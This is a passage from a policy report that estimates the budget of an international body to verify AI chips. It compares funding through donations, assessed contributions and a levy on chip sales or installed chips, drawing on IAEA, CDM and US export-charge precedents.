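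Donations also let states increase safeguards funding despite zero nominal growth in the regular budget, but they cost the United States more. As the sole donor, it would pay the whole of each extra euro for safeguards, compared with 64 cents through a balanced increase in the regular budget. In return for the other 36 cents, it could choose the project and stop paying the next year, without having permanently raised the regular budget. A government can reasonably want that control, but it makes the income unreliable for inspectors.

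Daugirdas adds that voluntary contributions can make an organisation less vulnerable when members withhold their compulsory ones. This works only if the organisation can move the money to where it is needed, but the IAEA cannot freely move gifts made for donors' own projects. It also helps if the donors and the late payers are different governments, but the IAEA's two largest late payers are also important donors, so a political dispute could cut off both kinds of income together.

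### Rules for accepting gifts

Daugirdas would regulate voluntary contributions rather than ban them, and outlines three possible limits. An organisation could require a minimum number of donors for each project, cap the share that any one donor may provide, and list in advance the conditions it will not accept. Curl recommends the same limits for an AI body, but would have it list the conditions it accepts, which is stricter because any other condition is forbidden. Under this version, a donor might be allowed to reserve money for vaccines but not for vaccines made in the donor's own country. A chip body could likewise let donors reserve money for training inspectors, and refuse any gift that named the state to be inspected.

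Capping each donor's share of the funding can reduce the total a body is able to accept. Suppose one government offers €5 million for a project and three others offer €1 million each. If no donor may supply more than 25 percent of the money raised, the body can accept only €1 million from the large donor, leaving €4 million for the project instead of €8 million. The cap protects the project's independence, but managers short of money would be under pressure to make exceptions, and Daugirdas warns that exceptions can gradually become normal practice.

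Donors might also make their demands in private conversation instead of in the written agreement. An organisation could make that harder by publishing the conditions attached to each gift. WHO publishes its donors' names and the amounts they give, but not the details of the restrictions, so outsiders cannot tell whether its staff have found several donors for sensitive work. Daugirdas thinks it is too early to draft exact rules for existing organisations, because so little is known about their informal practices. A new chip body would have no such practices and could put the limits in its founding documents.

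None of these limits would replace money that donors withdrew. Curl therefore also proposes that an AI body should be able to perform its core functions if every voluntary contribution disappeared. The IAEA would have trouble meeting this standard because its inspectors could still travel but would have a quarter less money for their instruments. A chip body could meet it by paying for factory counts, the registry and site visits with compulsory income, and keeping donations for extra work such as research into new monitoring devices. If a donor then left, the research would slow but the inspections would continue.

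## How large a chip verification budget would need to be

An international verification body would probably need between €56 million and €328 million a year to count AI chips and check their locations. If inspectors also had to monitor what the chips were doing, the annual cost would rise to at least €490 million, and perhaps to more than €5 billion, because someone would have to be present at every large data centre. These estimates combine counts of sites and chips with the IAEA's prices and many assumptions, so they are more useful for identifying what drives the cost than for predicting it. They also treat one dollar as one euro, which introduces a small error compared with the others.

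### What similar organisations spend

The IAEA's verification programme needs €223.7 million in 2026, including the part it hopes donors will pay. Other arms control inspectorates have smaller budgets. In recent years, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has had roughly €80 million a year, and the organisation that monitors for nuclear tests (CTBTO) has had about $130 million. The CTBTO relies more on instruments than on visits. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, puts its network at 300 sensor stations.

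National agencies can cost more. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million in 2027 to fund the bureau that enforces American export controls, which cover many goods besides chips. IAPS expects the bureau to be short of resources even if it gets the money.

Curl estimated in 2024 what an international AI organisation would cost, using the budgets of 20 existing organisations grouped by what they do. Enforcing standards, as a chip body would, would cost $50 million to $500 million a year, the same as political coordination. Building scientific consensus would cost $5 million to $50 million, managing crises $100 million to $1 billion, and joint research or sharing AI's benefits $1 billion to $10 billion each. The top of each range is ten times the bottom, and none of the ranges depends on how many sites inspectors would visit, so the method gives the same estimate for a body that counts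 chips as for one that watches every data centre. Curl also thinks politics would hold back a standards enforcer more than money would.

### Why the IAEA's averages mislead

A quick way to estimate the cost of a chip verification body is to divide the IAEA's budget by its workload. The agency carried out over 3,000 field activities at more than 1,300 facilities in 2024 (Midgley, 2025, *IAEA Unveils 2024 Annual Report*). Dividing the 2026 budget by these figures gives about €170,000 per facility or €75,000 per field activity. But less than a third of that budget goes to the divisions that carry out inspections.

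| IAEA verification in 2026 | € million |
|---|---|
| Inspection divisions | 70.1 |
| Planning, training, management and shared services | 36.1 |
| Instruments | 33.7 |
| Computer systems | 26.0 |
| Information analysis | 19.6 |
| Laboratories | 16.0 |
| Capital investment, special projects, the Iran deal and North Korea | 22.2 |
| Total | 223.7 |

The inspection divisions cost about €23,000 per field activity. Much of the other spending would not double if the number of sites doubled, but a new body would need a large part of it to inspect even ten sites.

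The average also covers inspections that require very different amounts of work. Ordinary safeguards in Iran alone take 15 percent of the inspection divisions' money. An annual stock check at a large nuclear plant can take up to ten inspectors one to two weeks, according to an IAEA publication that Baker cites. The average also depends on how many facilities are counted. Scher and colleagues count just over 700, which would raise it to about €320,000.

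### Prices and site counts

It is safer to build the budget up from its parts. The estimate uses four prices:

- A visit costs €25,000, slightly more than the IAEA's average for a field activity, and takes two inspectors three days.
- A resident inspector costs €250,000 a year, including pay, housing and travel, and spends 200 days on site. This is an assumption.
- A camera or sensor costs €20,000 a year. The IAEA has about 1,400 cameras and 400 other sensors, and its instruments budget works out at €19,000 for each. That is too high, because the same budget pays for seals and portable instruments.
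- Management, planning, training and information analysis add one third to everything else, as they do at the IAEA.

Software, laboratories and research have no natural unit price. The sums for them are judgements, made with the IAEA's spending in view.

A verification body would need to monitor few factories. Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants support the TSMC process behind most AI chips. Adding plants for memory, packaging and testing might bring the number to 15. The high case uses 40, to allow for China's own supply chain and new plants elsewhere. In Baker's 2023 count, TSMC, Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC each reported fewer than 20 modern plants, and many of those do not make AI chips.

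The number of data centres is much less certain, because nobody has published a full list of sites. The 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count would fill about 400 sites at an average of 50,000 chips each, or about 2,000 sites at an average of 10,000. The stock of chips has probably grown since that count.

### Scope (a): counting chips at the factories

Baker describes three ways a manufacturer could make chips secretly. It could under-report what its declared machines produce, hide extra machines in a declared plant, or build a secret plant. Inspectors can make the first two difficult by fitting instruments to the machines, comparing purchases of materials with declared output, and watching what leaves the plant.

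The 1987 arms control treaty on intermediate-range missiles offers a precedent for monitoring factory exits. For 13 years, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving certain missile plants, and sometimes x-ray them. They needed to check only vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Chips fit in a bag, so inspectors at a chip plant would have to follow each batch through the building as well as monitor the exits.

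The low case assumes two resident inspectors at each of 15 plants, the same number that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places at each commercial nuclear power plant. The high case assumes one inspector on duty at all times at each of 40 plants. Similarly, American slaughterhouses cannot operate unless a government inspector is on site. Chip plants run day and night, so keeping one inspector on duty takes 1,095 eight-hour shifts a year, or about 5.5 inspectors.

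This scope costs €28 million to €144 million a year, including 20 to 40 cameras and sensors per plant, a production database and a small laboratory to confirm what type of chip each plant is making. The upper end is well below what the IAEA spends on verification.

### Scope (b): adding a registry and stock checks

Once chips leave the factory, the body has to confirm that they stay where the registry lists them. It does not need to look at all 20 million. Baker, adapting an earlier equation, gives a formula for the number of chips to check each year:

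n = F × ln(1−p) / ln(1−M/N)

N is the number of chips in the registry, M the number missing, p the desired chance of finding at least one missing chip in a round of checks, and F the number of rounds a year. The reasoning is simple. Suppose that 10,000 of 20 million chips are missing. A chip picked at random then has a 99.95 percent chance of being in its place. Two picks both find their chips with a probability of 0.9995², and n picks with a probability of 0.9995ⁿ. For a 90 percent chance of detection, that last number has to fall to 0.1:

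n = ln(0.1) / ln(0.9995) ≈ 4,600

Monthly rounds would require about 55,000 chip checks a year. If an inspector can check 50 chips a day, that is about 1,100 inspector-days, which would cost under €5 million if each inspector-day costs as much as a visit.

The sample depends on the proportion of chips that are missing, so it grows quickly when inspectors look for smaller diversions.

| Chips missing from 20 million | Checks per round for 90% detection |
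|---|---|
| 100,000 | 460 |
| 10,000 | 4,600 |
| 1,000 | 46,000 |
| 32 | 1.4 million |

The last row matters for the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. They calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the treaty's limit on training runs, so 32 could reach it in one year. A random sample would almost certainly miss a diversion that small, but it would find one large enough for a secret frontier project.

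#### Travel costs more than counting

Reaching chips costs more than checking them. If 20 million chips are spread across 2,000 data centres of equal size, a random sample of 4,600 would include an average of 2.3 chips from each. Only about one site in ten would have no chips in the sample, so inspectors would have to visit some 1,800 sites to check an average of two or three chips at each. Doing this every month would cost about €540 million a year.

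Visiting fewer sites and checking more chips at each would save money, but if all the missing chips came from one place, inspectors could easily miss the loss. If one data centre had sold all its chips, inspectors who visited a tenth of the sites would have a one-in-ten chance of noticing.

Remote checks are a better way to save money. In the method IAPS describes, a trusted server sends a signal to a chip and times the reply, which shows how far away the chip could be. IAPS estimates that the chips' built-in software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. An owner can evade the test by manipulating the connection or taking over a server, and the test does not work on chips in transit or in a warehouse. But it can cover connected chips every month, so inspectors could visit just once or twice a year.

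A body could also ask owners to send it randomly chosen chips by courier within a day or two. IAPS says this would add only a small fraction to the chips that data centres already remove for repair. One American computing centre replaced about 0.45 percent of its chips a year. Requesting 4,600 chips a month would remove another 0.28 percent a year, increasing removals by more than half at that rate, though the burden would still be small. At an assumed €1,000 per return journey, the shipments would cost €55 million a year, about a tenth of the price of monthly visits. The body would need secure offices around the world to receive the chips.

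When inspectors visit a site, they may as well check a lot of chips. Two people could check 300 in three days. One such visit a year to each of 400 equally sized sites would cover 120,000 chips, enough for a 90 percent chance of finding a diversion of fewer than 400 chips.

The low case for this scope has 400 sites with one visit each, and the high case has 2,000 sites with two visits each. With the location servers and a registry, the running total is €56 million to €328 million.

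#### What stock checks cannot find

The formula assumes that inspectors will recognise a fake left in place of a missing chip. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to IAPS, the alleged scheme used non-working copies of servers, with labels and serial-number stickers, to replace equipment that was already gone. If inspectors recognised only half of such fakes, they would have to check twice as many chips. Switching each chip on and verifying its identity electronically would be more reliable, but slower.

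More importantly, inspectors can sample only the chips in the registry, which omits any made on a secret production line or hidden by a state before the agreement began. Factory inspections can deal with much of the secret production, and intelligence with much of the hidden stock. But however large the sample, a stock check can't show whether a declared chip in the right rack is being used for a forbidden training run.

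### Scope (c): watching what the chips do

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires continuous on-site verification at every declared cluster. If the verification body cannot be sure what the chips are doing, owners must switch them off, and inspectors must confirm that they stay off.

If data centres were staffed like the factories, two resident inspectors at each of 400 data centres would mean 800 people, at a cost of €200 million a year before overheads. Keeping one person on duty at all times in 2,000 data centres would take 11,000 people and cost €2.75 billion on the same basis. The table shows what each scope adds to the one before it.

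| € million a year | (a) low | (a) high | (b) adds, low | (b) adds, high | (c) adds, low | (c) adds, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 15 | 40 | 400 | 2,000 | same 400 | same 2,000 |
| Inspector-days | 6,000 | 44,000 | 2,400 | 24,000 | 160,000 | 2.2 million |
| Inspectors | 7.5 | 55 | 10 | 100 | 200 | 2,750 |
| Equipment | 6 | 32 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 80 | 800 |
| Software | 5 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 90 |
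| Laboratories | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 10 |
| Research | 2 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 20 | 100 |
| Overheads | 7 | 36 | 7 | 46 | 109 | 1,250 |
| Added cost | 28 | 144 | 28 | 184 | 436 | 5,000 |
| Running total | 28 | 144 | 56 | 328 | 492 | 5,328 |

The high case for scope (c) seems unlikely, because the body would have to recruit 11,000 people who understand AI data centres, in competition with the companies that build them. Governments would probably merge sites, accept weaker checks or switch chips off long before the body reached that number.

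#### Replacing people with sensors

Better monitoring devices could remove most of this cost. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is fairly optimistic that measuring a chip's power use and its communication with other chips can distinguish training from other work. The equipment might be somewhat expensive and take months or years to mass-produce, but it probably needs no substantially new technology. If sensors replaced resident inspectors, the low case would fall from €492 million to €225 million, about what the IAEA needs for verification.

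Sensors also create work for staff. Programs that classify computing jobs have recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, but nobody has systematically tested them against owners who are trying to deceive them. If 2,000 data centres each ran 100 large jobs a day and the program misread 5 percent of them, it would make 10,000 errors a day, and staff would have to check at least the false alarms. The program would have to be far more accurate before it could replace many people.

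Meters built into the chips would be harder to fool but would take longer to introduce. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years before enough chips have them. A body that began with resident inspectors might therefore need to keep them for five and a half to eight years. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic and think owners could retrofit existing chips in one to two years if the body were already tracking the chips.

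Even in the low case, resident inspectors and their share of the overheads cost €267 million a year. If research let them leave one year earlier, the saving would pay for more than thirteen years of the research programme at its estimated €20 million a year. If governments want checks on how chips are used, research is probably the last thing they should cut.

### The assumption that matters most

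The number of data centres where someone has to be present moves the total more than anything else. Changing one input at a time in the €5.3 billion case shows the difference:

| Change | New total |
|---|---|
| 400 data centres instead of 2,000 | €1.4 billion |
| No resident inspectors at data centres | €1.7 billion |
| Two residents per data centre instead of a post filled at all times | €3.0 billion |
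| Twice as many factories | €5.4 billion |

Because the draft treaty's threshold is only 16 H100s, small clusters could push the number of sites far above 2,000. If 5 percent of the world's chips were in clusters of 100, they would add 10,000 sites. Visiting each one once a year would cost €333 million with overheads, doubling the high estimate for scope (b). Two resident inspectors at each would cost €5 billion before overheads.

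The body's power to make states gather their chips into fewer places is therefore also its best means of controlling costs, although Scher and colleagues defend it mainly on security grounds. Belfield would instead save money by inspecting only the largest clusters and treating inspections as a long-term goal. The IAEA did not agree on its own model for inspections until the early 1970s, 13 years after it was founded. Belfield's approach is affordable, but it leaves out the smaller clusters, which satellites are most likely to miss.

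An agreement that lowers its threshold as AI training becomes more efficient will cost more over time. Koopmanschap and Barten note that enforcement becomes more expensive as more actors gain the means to break the rules. A budget fixed in the first year would soon be too small, as the IAEA's has become under zero nominal growth.

### Baker's comparison with the IAEA

Baker estimated in 2023 that inspecting AI chips might cost less than inspecting nuclear material, and would cost at most about ten times as much. Baker stressed that the calculation was rough, and it compared workloads without pricing them.

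The comparison with nuclear inspections used three measures. The IAEA was carrying out about 2,900 inspections a year, while the world had only 100 to 1,000 large data centres, few of them full of AI chips. IAEA inspectors examined about 165,000 seals and other objects a year, and chip inspectors would need to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips. In lost production, nuclear inspections cost about 0.002 percent of the world's economic output, and chip inspections might cost 0.006 percent.

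Some of the assumptions behind these numbers were deliberately cautious and remain so. Baker allowed for 2.5 billion usable chips, about 125 times the stock that Epoch AI counted, and assumed for the sake of argument that AI chips produce the entire world's output. Other assumptions are now out of date. Baker assumed that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year, using as a reference point a Google model trained on about 6,000 chips over two months. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, 10,000 H100s could cross the limit in little more than a day. The data-centre count also predates most of the recent construction.

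The biggest difference is how the body would check how chips are used. Baker assumed that mechanisms on the chips would do this, and that inspectors would only confirm that the mechanisms were present and intact. Those mechanisms are not ready, but even without them Baker's conclusion holds up well for scope (b), which costs between a quarter and one and a half times the IAEA's verification budget. Scope (c) costs between two and twenty-four times that budget, so its high case is well outside Baker's range.

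### Costs outside the body's budget

Chip owners and governments would bear large costs outside the verification body's budget, so a levy or state contributions would not have to cover them.

A stock check can interrupt work on many chips besides the one inspectors want to see. Baker allowed for 100 chips to be out of use for a day per check. A $31,000 chip that lasts five years costs its owner about $17 a day, so 55,000 checks would cost owners about $94 million a year, roughly twenty times what the body would pay for the counting. If each check stopped only one eight-chip server, the cost to owners would fall to about $7.5 million.

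Monitoring devices could be a much larger expense. At an assumed €500 per chip, fitting 20 million chips would cost €10 billion, or €2 billion a year over five years. If the body had to buy the devices, the low case for scope (c) would rise from about €0.5 billion to €2.5 billion a year. If the agreement made owners buy them, the body's budget would not change, but the body would have to make sure that owners had not tampered with them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one design in which meters built into the chip would take up less than 1 percent of an H100's circuitry. Chipmakers would bear the cost of these meters.

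Shutdowns could be expensive too. A data centre with 100,000 chips loses about $12 million if it sits idle for a week, enough to pay two resident inspectors for more than twenty years. Its owner would have good reason to want an inspectorate with enough staff to resolve doubts quickly.

Governments would pay for most of the search for secret sites, through their own intelligence agencies. The IAEA needs only €4.6 million in 2026 for satellite images and similar analysis, and a chip body could afford as much, but images alone seldom expose a hidden programme. The IAEA has investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities in four countries. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it did so mainly because of tips from national intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had special powers after the Gulf War. Baker concludes that such tips appear to be irreplaceable. A chip body would also depend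 on them, and no plausible budget would let it build its own intelligence service.

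## How a levy on AI chips would raise and deliver the money

At current chip sales, a levy of 0.125 percent would cover an international verification budget of $500 million a year, and buyers would hardly notice it. Getting the money to the inspectors would be harder, because national governments would have to make firms pay and the United States alone could stop most of the income.

### The rate

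The levy rate is the verification body's budget divided by the levy base, which is whatever governments charge the levy on. If the base is the value of chips sold, Nvidia's accounts are the best guide to its size. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products, 110 percent more than a year earlier. Four quarters at that level would total about $430 billion in sales.

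Sales over the past year were lower, because the company has grown so fast. Nvidia (2026) reports total revenue of $68.1 billion for the quarter to January, and Nvidia's *Quarterly Results* (2026) reports $96.2 billion for the quarter to July, 18 percent more than in the quarter before. Adding that earlier quarter and the latest quarter's $115.8 billion brings the total for the four quarters to about $362 billion. Data-centre products probably account for about $335 billion of that.

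These figures include networking equipment, so they overstate Nvidia's chip sales. They also leave out every other company's chips. A round $400 billion is a reasonable working figure for the whole market:

$500 million ÷ $400 billion = 0.125 percent

The table repeats the calculation for the budgets estimated earlier, again treating one euro as one dollar. The last column shows how much owners would pay per chip each year if an equal fee on 20 million installed chips funded each budget instead.

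| What the body does | Annual budget | Share of $400 billion in sales | Annual fee per installed chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts and locates chips, low estimate | $56 million | 0.014% | $3 |
| Counts and locates chips, high estimate | $328 million | 0.082% | $16 |
| Illustrative budget | $500 million | 0.125% | $25 |
| Also monitors use, high estimate | $5.3 billion | 1.3% | $266 |

A 0.125 percent levy on a $31,000 chip is $39. Nvidia takes in $500 million about every nine and a half hours. Even if the true base were only $200 billion, a 0.25 percent levy would raise that amount.

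A fixed rate would soon raise the wrong amount. In the autumn of 2025 Nvidia's data-centre sales were running at about $205 billion a year, so raising $500 million from them would have required a levy of 0.24 percent. The same rate would now bring in more than $1 billion. Members would do better to agree on the budget first and recalculate the rate every year.

### What to charge

A levy set as a percentage of sales rises with the price of chips, so under a binding cap it would collect part of the scarcity rent. But somebody has to verify the price. Nvidia sells many chips inside complete systems, and a seller could assign a low price to the chips and a high one to the cabling and software. Google designs AI chips and runs many of them in its own data centres, so those chips have no sale price and tax authorities would have to estimate one.

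A fixed charge per chip avoids this problem, and inspectors would already be counting the chips. But the charge would be the same for the most powerful chip as for the weakest, which would give designers a small reason to build fewer, larger chips. A charge per unit of computing power would remove that incentive, though members would have to agree on how to measure computing power and update the measure as designs changed.

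A registration fee is an annual charge on each installed chip, and it applies even when no one is making new chips. A $25 fee would equal about a day and a half of depreciation on a $31,000 chip. Owners would pay it to keep their chips in the registry, which the verification body would need even without the fee.

Governments could also charge AI developers based on what they invest. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest that companies might put 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay outside assessors. They expect contributions of $10 million to $50 million, about 0.05 percent of the $19 billion to $100 billion they say top companies spend. Those totals cover all capital spending, so a company would owe less if it counted only its general-purpose AI projects.

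The proposed voluntary industry fund would pay for testing AI models, and it would need a much larger base to support a chip inspectorate. Raising $500 million at a rate of 0.05 percent would require $1 trillion of capital spending. The proposal presents the fund's automatic growth with the pace of development as an advantage, but the fund would also shrink automatically if development slowed. Companies could also keep disputing which buildings, power supplies and chips were for general-purpose AI. A levy based on the number of chips would leave much less room for argument.

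### Where to collect it

Governments could collect a levy at four points between the factory and the data centre.

| Collection point | Main payers | Main way to evade it | Who could block the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | TSMC, for about 90 percent of the most advanced chips | Secret or under-reported production | Mainly Taiwan |
| Chip designer | Nvidia, then a few others | Undervaluing chips sold in systems or kept for own use | Mainly the United States |
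| Importer | Server makers, distributors and data-centre companies in many countries | Smuggling and false labels | Each importing country, for its own share |
| Data-centre owner | A few giant cloud companies, then many smaller firms | Leaving chips off the registry | Each host country, above all the United States |

#### Factories

A levy collected at chip factories would have the fewest payers, and inspectors would already be there. But TSMC receives only a fraction of a chip's final price. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75 percent, so all its suppliers together get about a quarter of its revenue. A percentage levy on TSMC's prices would have to be more than four times as high as one on Nvidia's to raise the same money. And if a cap pushed up the price of chips, much of the gain could go to Nvidia rather than TSMC. A fixed charge per chip would work better at the factory.

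China would object to Taiwan signing a treaty as a state. Taiwan could still collect the levy under its own law, but the body would have little recourse if Taiwan stopped.

#### Designers

Chip designers know what their customers paid, and large listed companies publish audited accounts. Designers may have much worse records of where the chips went afterwards. *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026) reports that members of Congress questioned Nvidia's top lawyer in December 2026 about smuggling to China and concluded that nobody at the company was in charge of export-control compliance. Brian Mast, a Republican committee chairman, said Nvidia's controls probably resembled those of a company that makes chips for video games.

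This would matter less for a levy than for export controls. If the rate is the same everywhere, the tax office needs to know how many chips Nvidia sold and for how much, but not whether they ended up in Texas or Malaysia. Inspectors could compare the company's tax return with their own count at the factory. A large gap would suggest that somebody had miscounted, was holding stock or was hiding chips.

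#### Importers

Almost every country has a customs service that can collect the levy from importers. But a levy on imports misses chips that never cross a border, such as those made in China and used in Chinese data centres. Other chips cross several borders on the way from the factory to a finished server, so governments would need a system of credits to avoid charging them repeatedly.

Importers can also use middlemen to avoid a levy. The Tax Policy Center notes that firms avoided American tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018 by shipping the goods through Vietnam. If all parties to an agreement charged the same rate, most of the incentive to do this would disappear, except through countries that had stayed out. At $39 a chip, few people would go to the trouble just to avoid the levy. Someone who smuggled a chip to escape the cap would also avoid the levy, but preventing that would mainly be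 the inspectors' job.

#### Owners

Data-centre owners are more numerous, but the largest would pay most of the levy. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that the biggest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of data-centre products in Nvidia's latest quarter, or 56 percent. Other cloud providers, industrial firms and businesses bought the remaining $47.5 billion, and their purchases were growing faster.

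Finding the smaller owners would take work, since even Epoch AI could not trace all the world's chips. The United Nations brief on verification also warns that smugglers could divert chips before installation, and that AI developers could rent computing power in another jurisdiction. Renting elsewhere would not avoid the fee if the host country also charged it.

Governments would probably do best to collect a levy on new chips from the chips' designers, using the factory count as a check. Owners would naturally pay a registration fee. But the point where governments can collect most easily is also where one government can most easily cut off the money.

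### From the company to the inspectors

Member states would do most of the work:

1. Members approve a budget and set a rate.
2. Each state passes a law that obliges firms in its territory to pay.
3. Firms declare their sales or installed chips, say every quarter, and inspectors compare the declarations with the factory counts and the registry.
4. National tax authorities collect the money, audit doubtful declarations and fine firms that do not pay.
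5. The authorities transfer the money to the body's international account by a fixed date.

The last step, passing the money to the verification body, is the weakest. A government can withhold the levy revenue it has collected, just as it can withhold an assessed contribution. In the United States, tax revenue goes to the Treasury, and the Constitution forbids spending it without an appropriation by Congress. Unless Congress appropriated the levy permanently, it would decide each year whether the body got the money, so the body could run out of cash even if Nvidia paid on time.

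Firms could instead pay the levy directly into the international account, with national law used only to punish those that did not. A government could still repeal the law or order firms to stop paying, but either act would be public and more noticeable than a late transfer. Direct payment would also stop governments from using money collected for inspectors to cover other spending before passing it on.

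Private firms already pay fees to an international body under the UN's carbon-credit scheme, the Clean Development Mechanism, because they want credits they can sell. A chip owner gets nothing so valuable from an inspection, so the agreement would have to create an incentive to pay, for example by prohibiting owners from running a chip until they had registered it and paid the fee.

### What a cap does to the income

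Income from a fixed charge per chip rises and falls with production, so a cap that halves output also halves income. Income from a percentage levy also depends on how far the price rises, which depends in turn on the elasticity of demand, a measure of how strongly buyers respond to price. An elasticity of −2 means a 1 percent rise in price reduces the quantity buyers want by about 2 percent, while an elasticity of −0.5 means a reduction of about half a percent.

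If the elasticity, ε, stays the same at every price, the quantity Q that buyers want at price P is

Q = k × P^ε

where k is a constant. Turning this round gives the price at which buyers want exactly the capped quantity, and multiplying that price by the quantity shows how the value of sales changes:

value of sales ∝ Q^(1 + 1/ε)

If output halves and the elasticity is −2, the exponent is 0.5, so the value of sales falls to about 0.71 (0.5^0.5) of its original level. If the elasticity is −0.5, the exponent is −1, so the value of sales doubles. The next table starts from $500 million a year and leaves both rates unchanged.

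| Elasticity | Price after output halves | Value of sales | Income from percentage levy | Income from charge per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4 times as high | 200% | $1,000 million | $250 million |
| −1 | 2 times as high | 100% | $500 million | $250 million |
| −2 | 1.4 times as high | 71% | $354 million | $250 million |

In the invented example from the start of the report, a cap cut sales from ten million chips to six million and raised the price from $30,000 to $45,000 per chip. The total value of sales fell from $300 billion to $270 billion. Income from a percentage levy would have fallen by 10 percent, and income from a fixed charge per chip would have fallen by 40 percent.

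Nobody has ever halved the world's supply of AI chips, so any estimate of the elasticity is a guess. If the agreement also reduced demand, the value of sales could fall by more than half.

If chip sales fell from $400 billion to $284 billion, members could still raise $500 million by increasing the rate to 0.18 percent. Recalculating the rate every year would also remove a reason for the body's staff to avoid recommending a tighter cap. With a fixed charge per chip, the body would lose money whenever members tightened the cap.

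If production stopped altogether, a percentage levy on new chips would raise nothing, whatever the rate, but the body would still have to watch the idle factories and check the 20 million chips already in use. A registration fee on chips in use would keep bringing in money. If chips lasted five years and a fifth of the original stock were retired each year, half would be gone after two and a half years. The fee would then have to double to $50 to raise the same sum, although owners who couldn't buy replacements would probably keep old chips running longer.

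If owners owed the fee until the body certified a chip's destruction, as in the draft treaty's registry rules, they would have to keep paying for missing chips. The fee is far too small to deter someone from selling a chip worth thousands of dollars on the black market, but it would encourage honest owners to keep the registry up to date.

### How fees have worked for the UN climate secretariat

The climate secretariat's low rating for usage-based fees comes from a comparison of four ways to pay for its emissions-trading system. UNFCCC rated them as follows:

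| Option | Do users pay? | Stability | Self-financing | Administrative overheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core budget | No | High | No | Low |
| Voluntary contributions | No | Low | No | Low |
| Usage-based fees | Yes | Low | Yes | High |
| Fixed fees for participating countries | Yes | High | No | Medium |

A usage-based fee might apply to each transaction or each report that experts review. The secretariat would need a billing system and would have to set the fees before knowing how many transactions there would be. If fewer countries took part, the others might have to pay much more. The paper suggests that another source might have to fund a minimum level of service.

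Fixed fees are rated higher because every participating country pays them whether it trades or not. The ratings are the secretariat staff's own judgements, although the criteria draw partly on experience of collecting fees for an older emissions registry.

A registration fee would resemble the fixed fees, which the secretariat expects to be stable partly because it could suspend the access of any country that didn't pay. An inspectorate cannot use that penalty, because stopping inspections would reward a country for not paying. The penalty has to be the loss of something the payer wants, such as permission to run chips or import more.

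#### The Clean Development Mechanism

The secretariat has also kept a fee-funded body running through the collapse of the market its fees depended on. The Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) gave credits to projects that cut emissions in developing countries, and richer countries could buy these credits to meet their own targets. Project developers paid a registration fee and then a charge for the credits they received. According to the CDM Executive Board, the registration fee was in effect an advance on the first year's charge, so both payments depended on demand for credits.

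In 2008 the system raised $30.9 million by 22 October, of which $16.1 million came from registration fees and $14.7 million from the charge on credits. The CDM Executive Board's *Status of income and expenditure to support CDM activities* (2008) called the system "self financing".

Demand then collapsed, and by September 2014 the numbers of new projects and of projects issuing credits had fallen significantly. The board blamed this partly on the recession in its report to governments, according to IISD, a think tank that follows UN negotiations. Three years later demand was still low compared with the Kyoto Protocol's first phase, which ended in 2012, according to the CDM Executive Board's *Annual report of the Executive Board of the clean development mechanism*. Income in 2018 was about $11 million, according to UNFCCC (2020). That was $2 million more than the secretariat had forecast, but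 little more than a third of what the CDM had raised in less than ten months of 2008.

The CDM stayed solvent on savings from years when its income was high. UNFCCC (2022) shows that it entered 2021 with $75.2 million carried over from 2020 and a separate reserve of $45 million, together enough for eight years of spending at the 2021 level of $14.5 million. Income had also recovered to $22.3 million, and the CDM could afford to transfer $40 million to the mechanism that replaced it under the Paris Agreement.

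A chip body could build up savings too, but a collapse in levy income would leave it in a worse position than the CDM. The CDM had fewer carbon projects to review once developers stopped proposing them. If firms stopped making chips, inspectors would still have just as many data centres to visit and might have more reason to suspect secret production.

### The American charge on chip sales to China

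The United States has already charged chipmakers far more than a verification body would need. President Trump negotiated the 15 percent deal of 2025 with a company. According to the Tax Policy Center, he said he had first asked for 20 percent.

Later that year Trump allowed Nvidia to sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang told Congress that this time Trump first demanded 50 percent of the sales, Huang suggested 15, and they settled on 25 (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). Huang said Nvidia would also pay 25 percent, which is 200 times the illustrative levy, on its newer Blackwell chips if the government asked.

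#### Turning an export charge into an import tariff

The US Constitution forbids export taxes: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". Nvidia's general counsel reportedly warned that there was no legal basis for directly paying the government a share of the company's chip sales to China (*Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales*, a newsletter article by The Intellectualist, 2026).

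In January 2026 the administration instead imposed a 25 percent tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips imported for use outside the United States, as White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains. The National Law Review advised companies that import H200s and re-export them to China to account for the tariff. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they re-export, but EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) notes that the government allows no such refund for this tariff. The charge therefore falls on exports to China, although customs officers collect it when the chips enter the United States.

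This is clever, but it would be a poor model for an international levy because it works only if the chips pass through American territory. The president also created it by proclamation, so a later president could presumably remove it the same way.

#### Money that came and went within months

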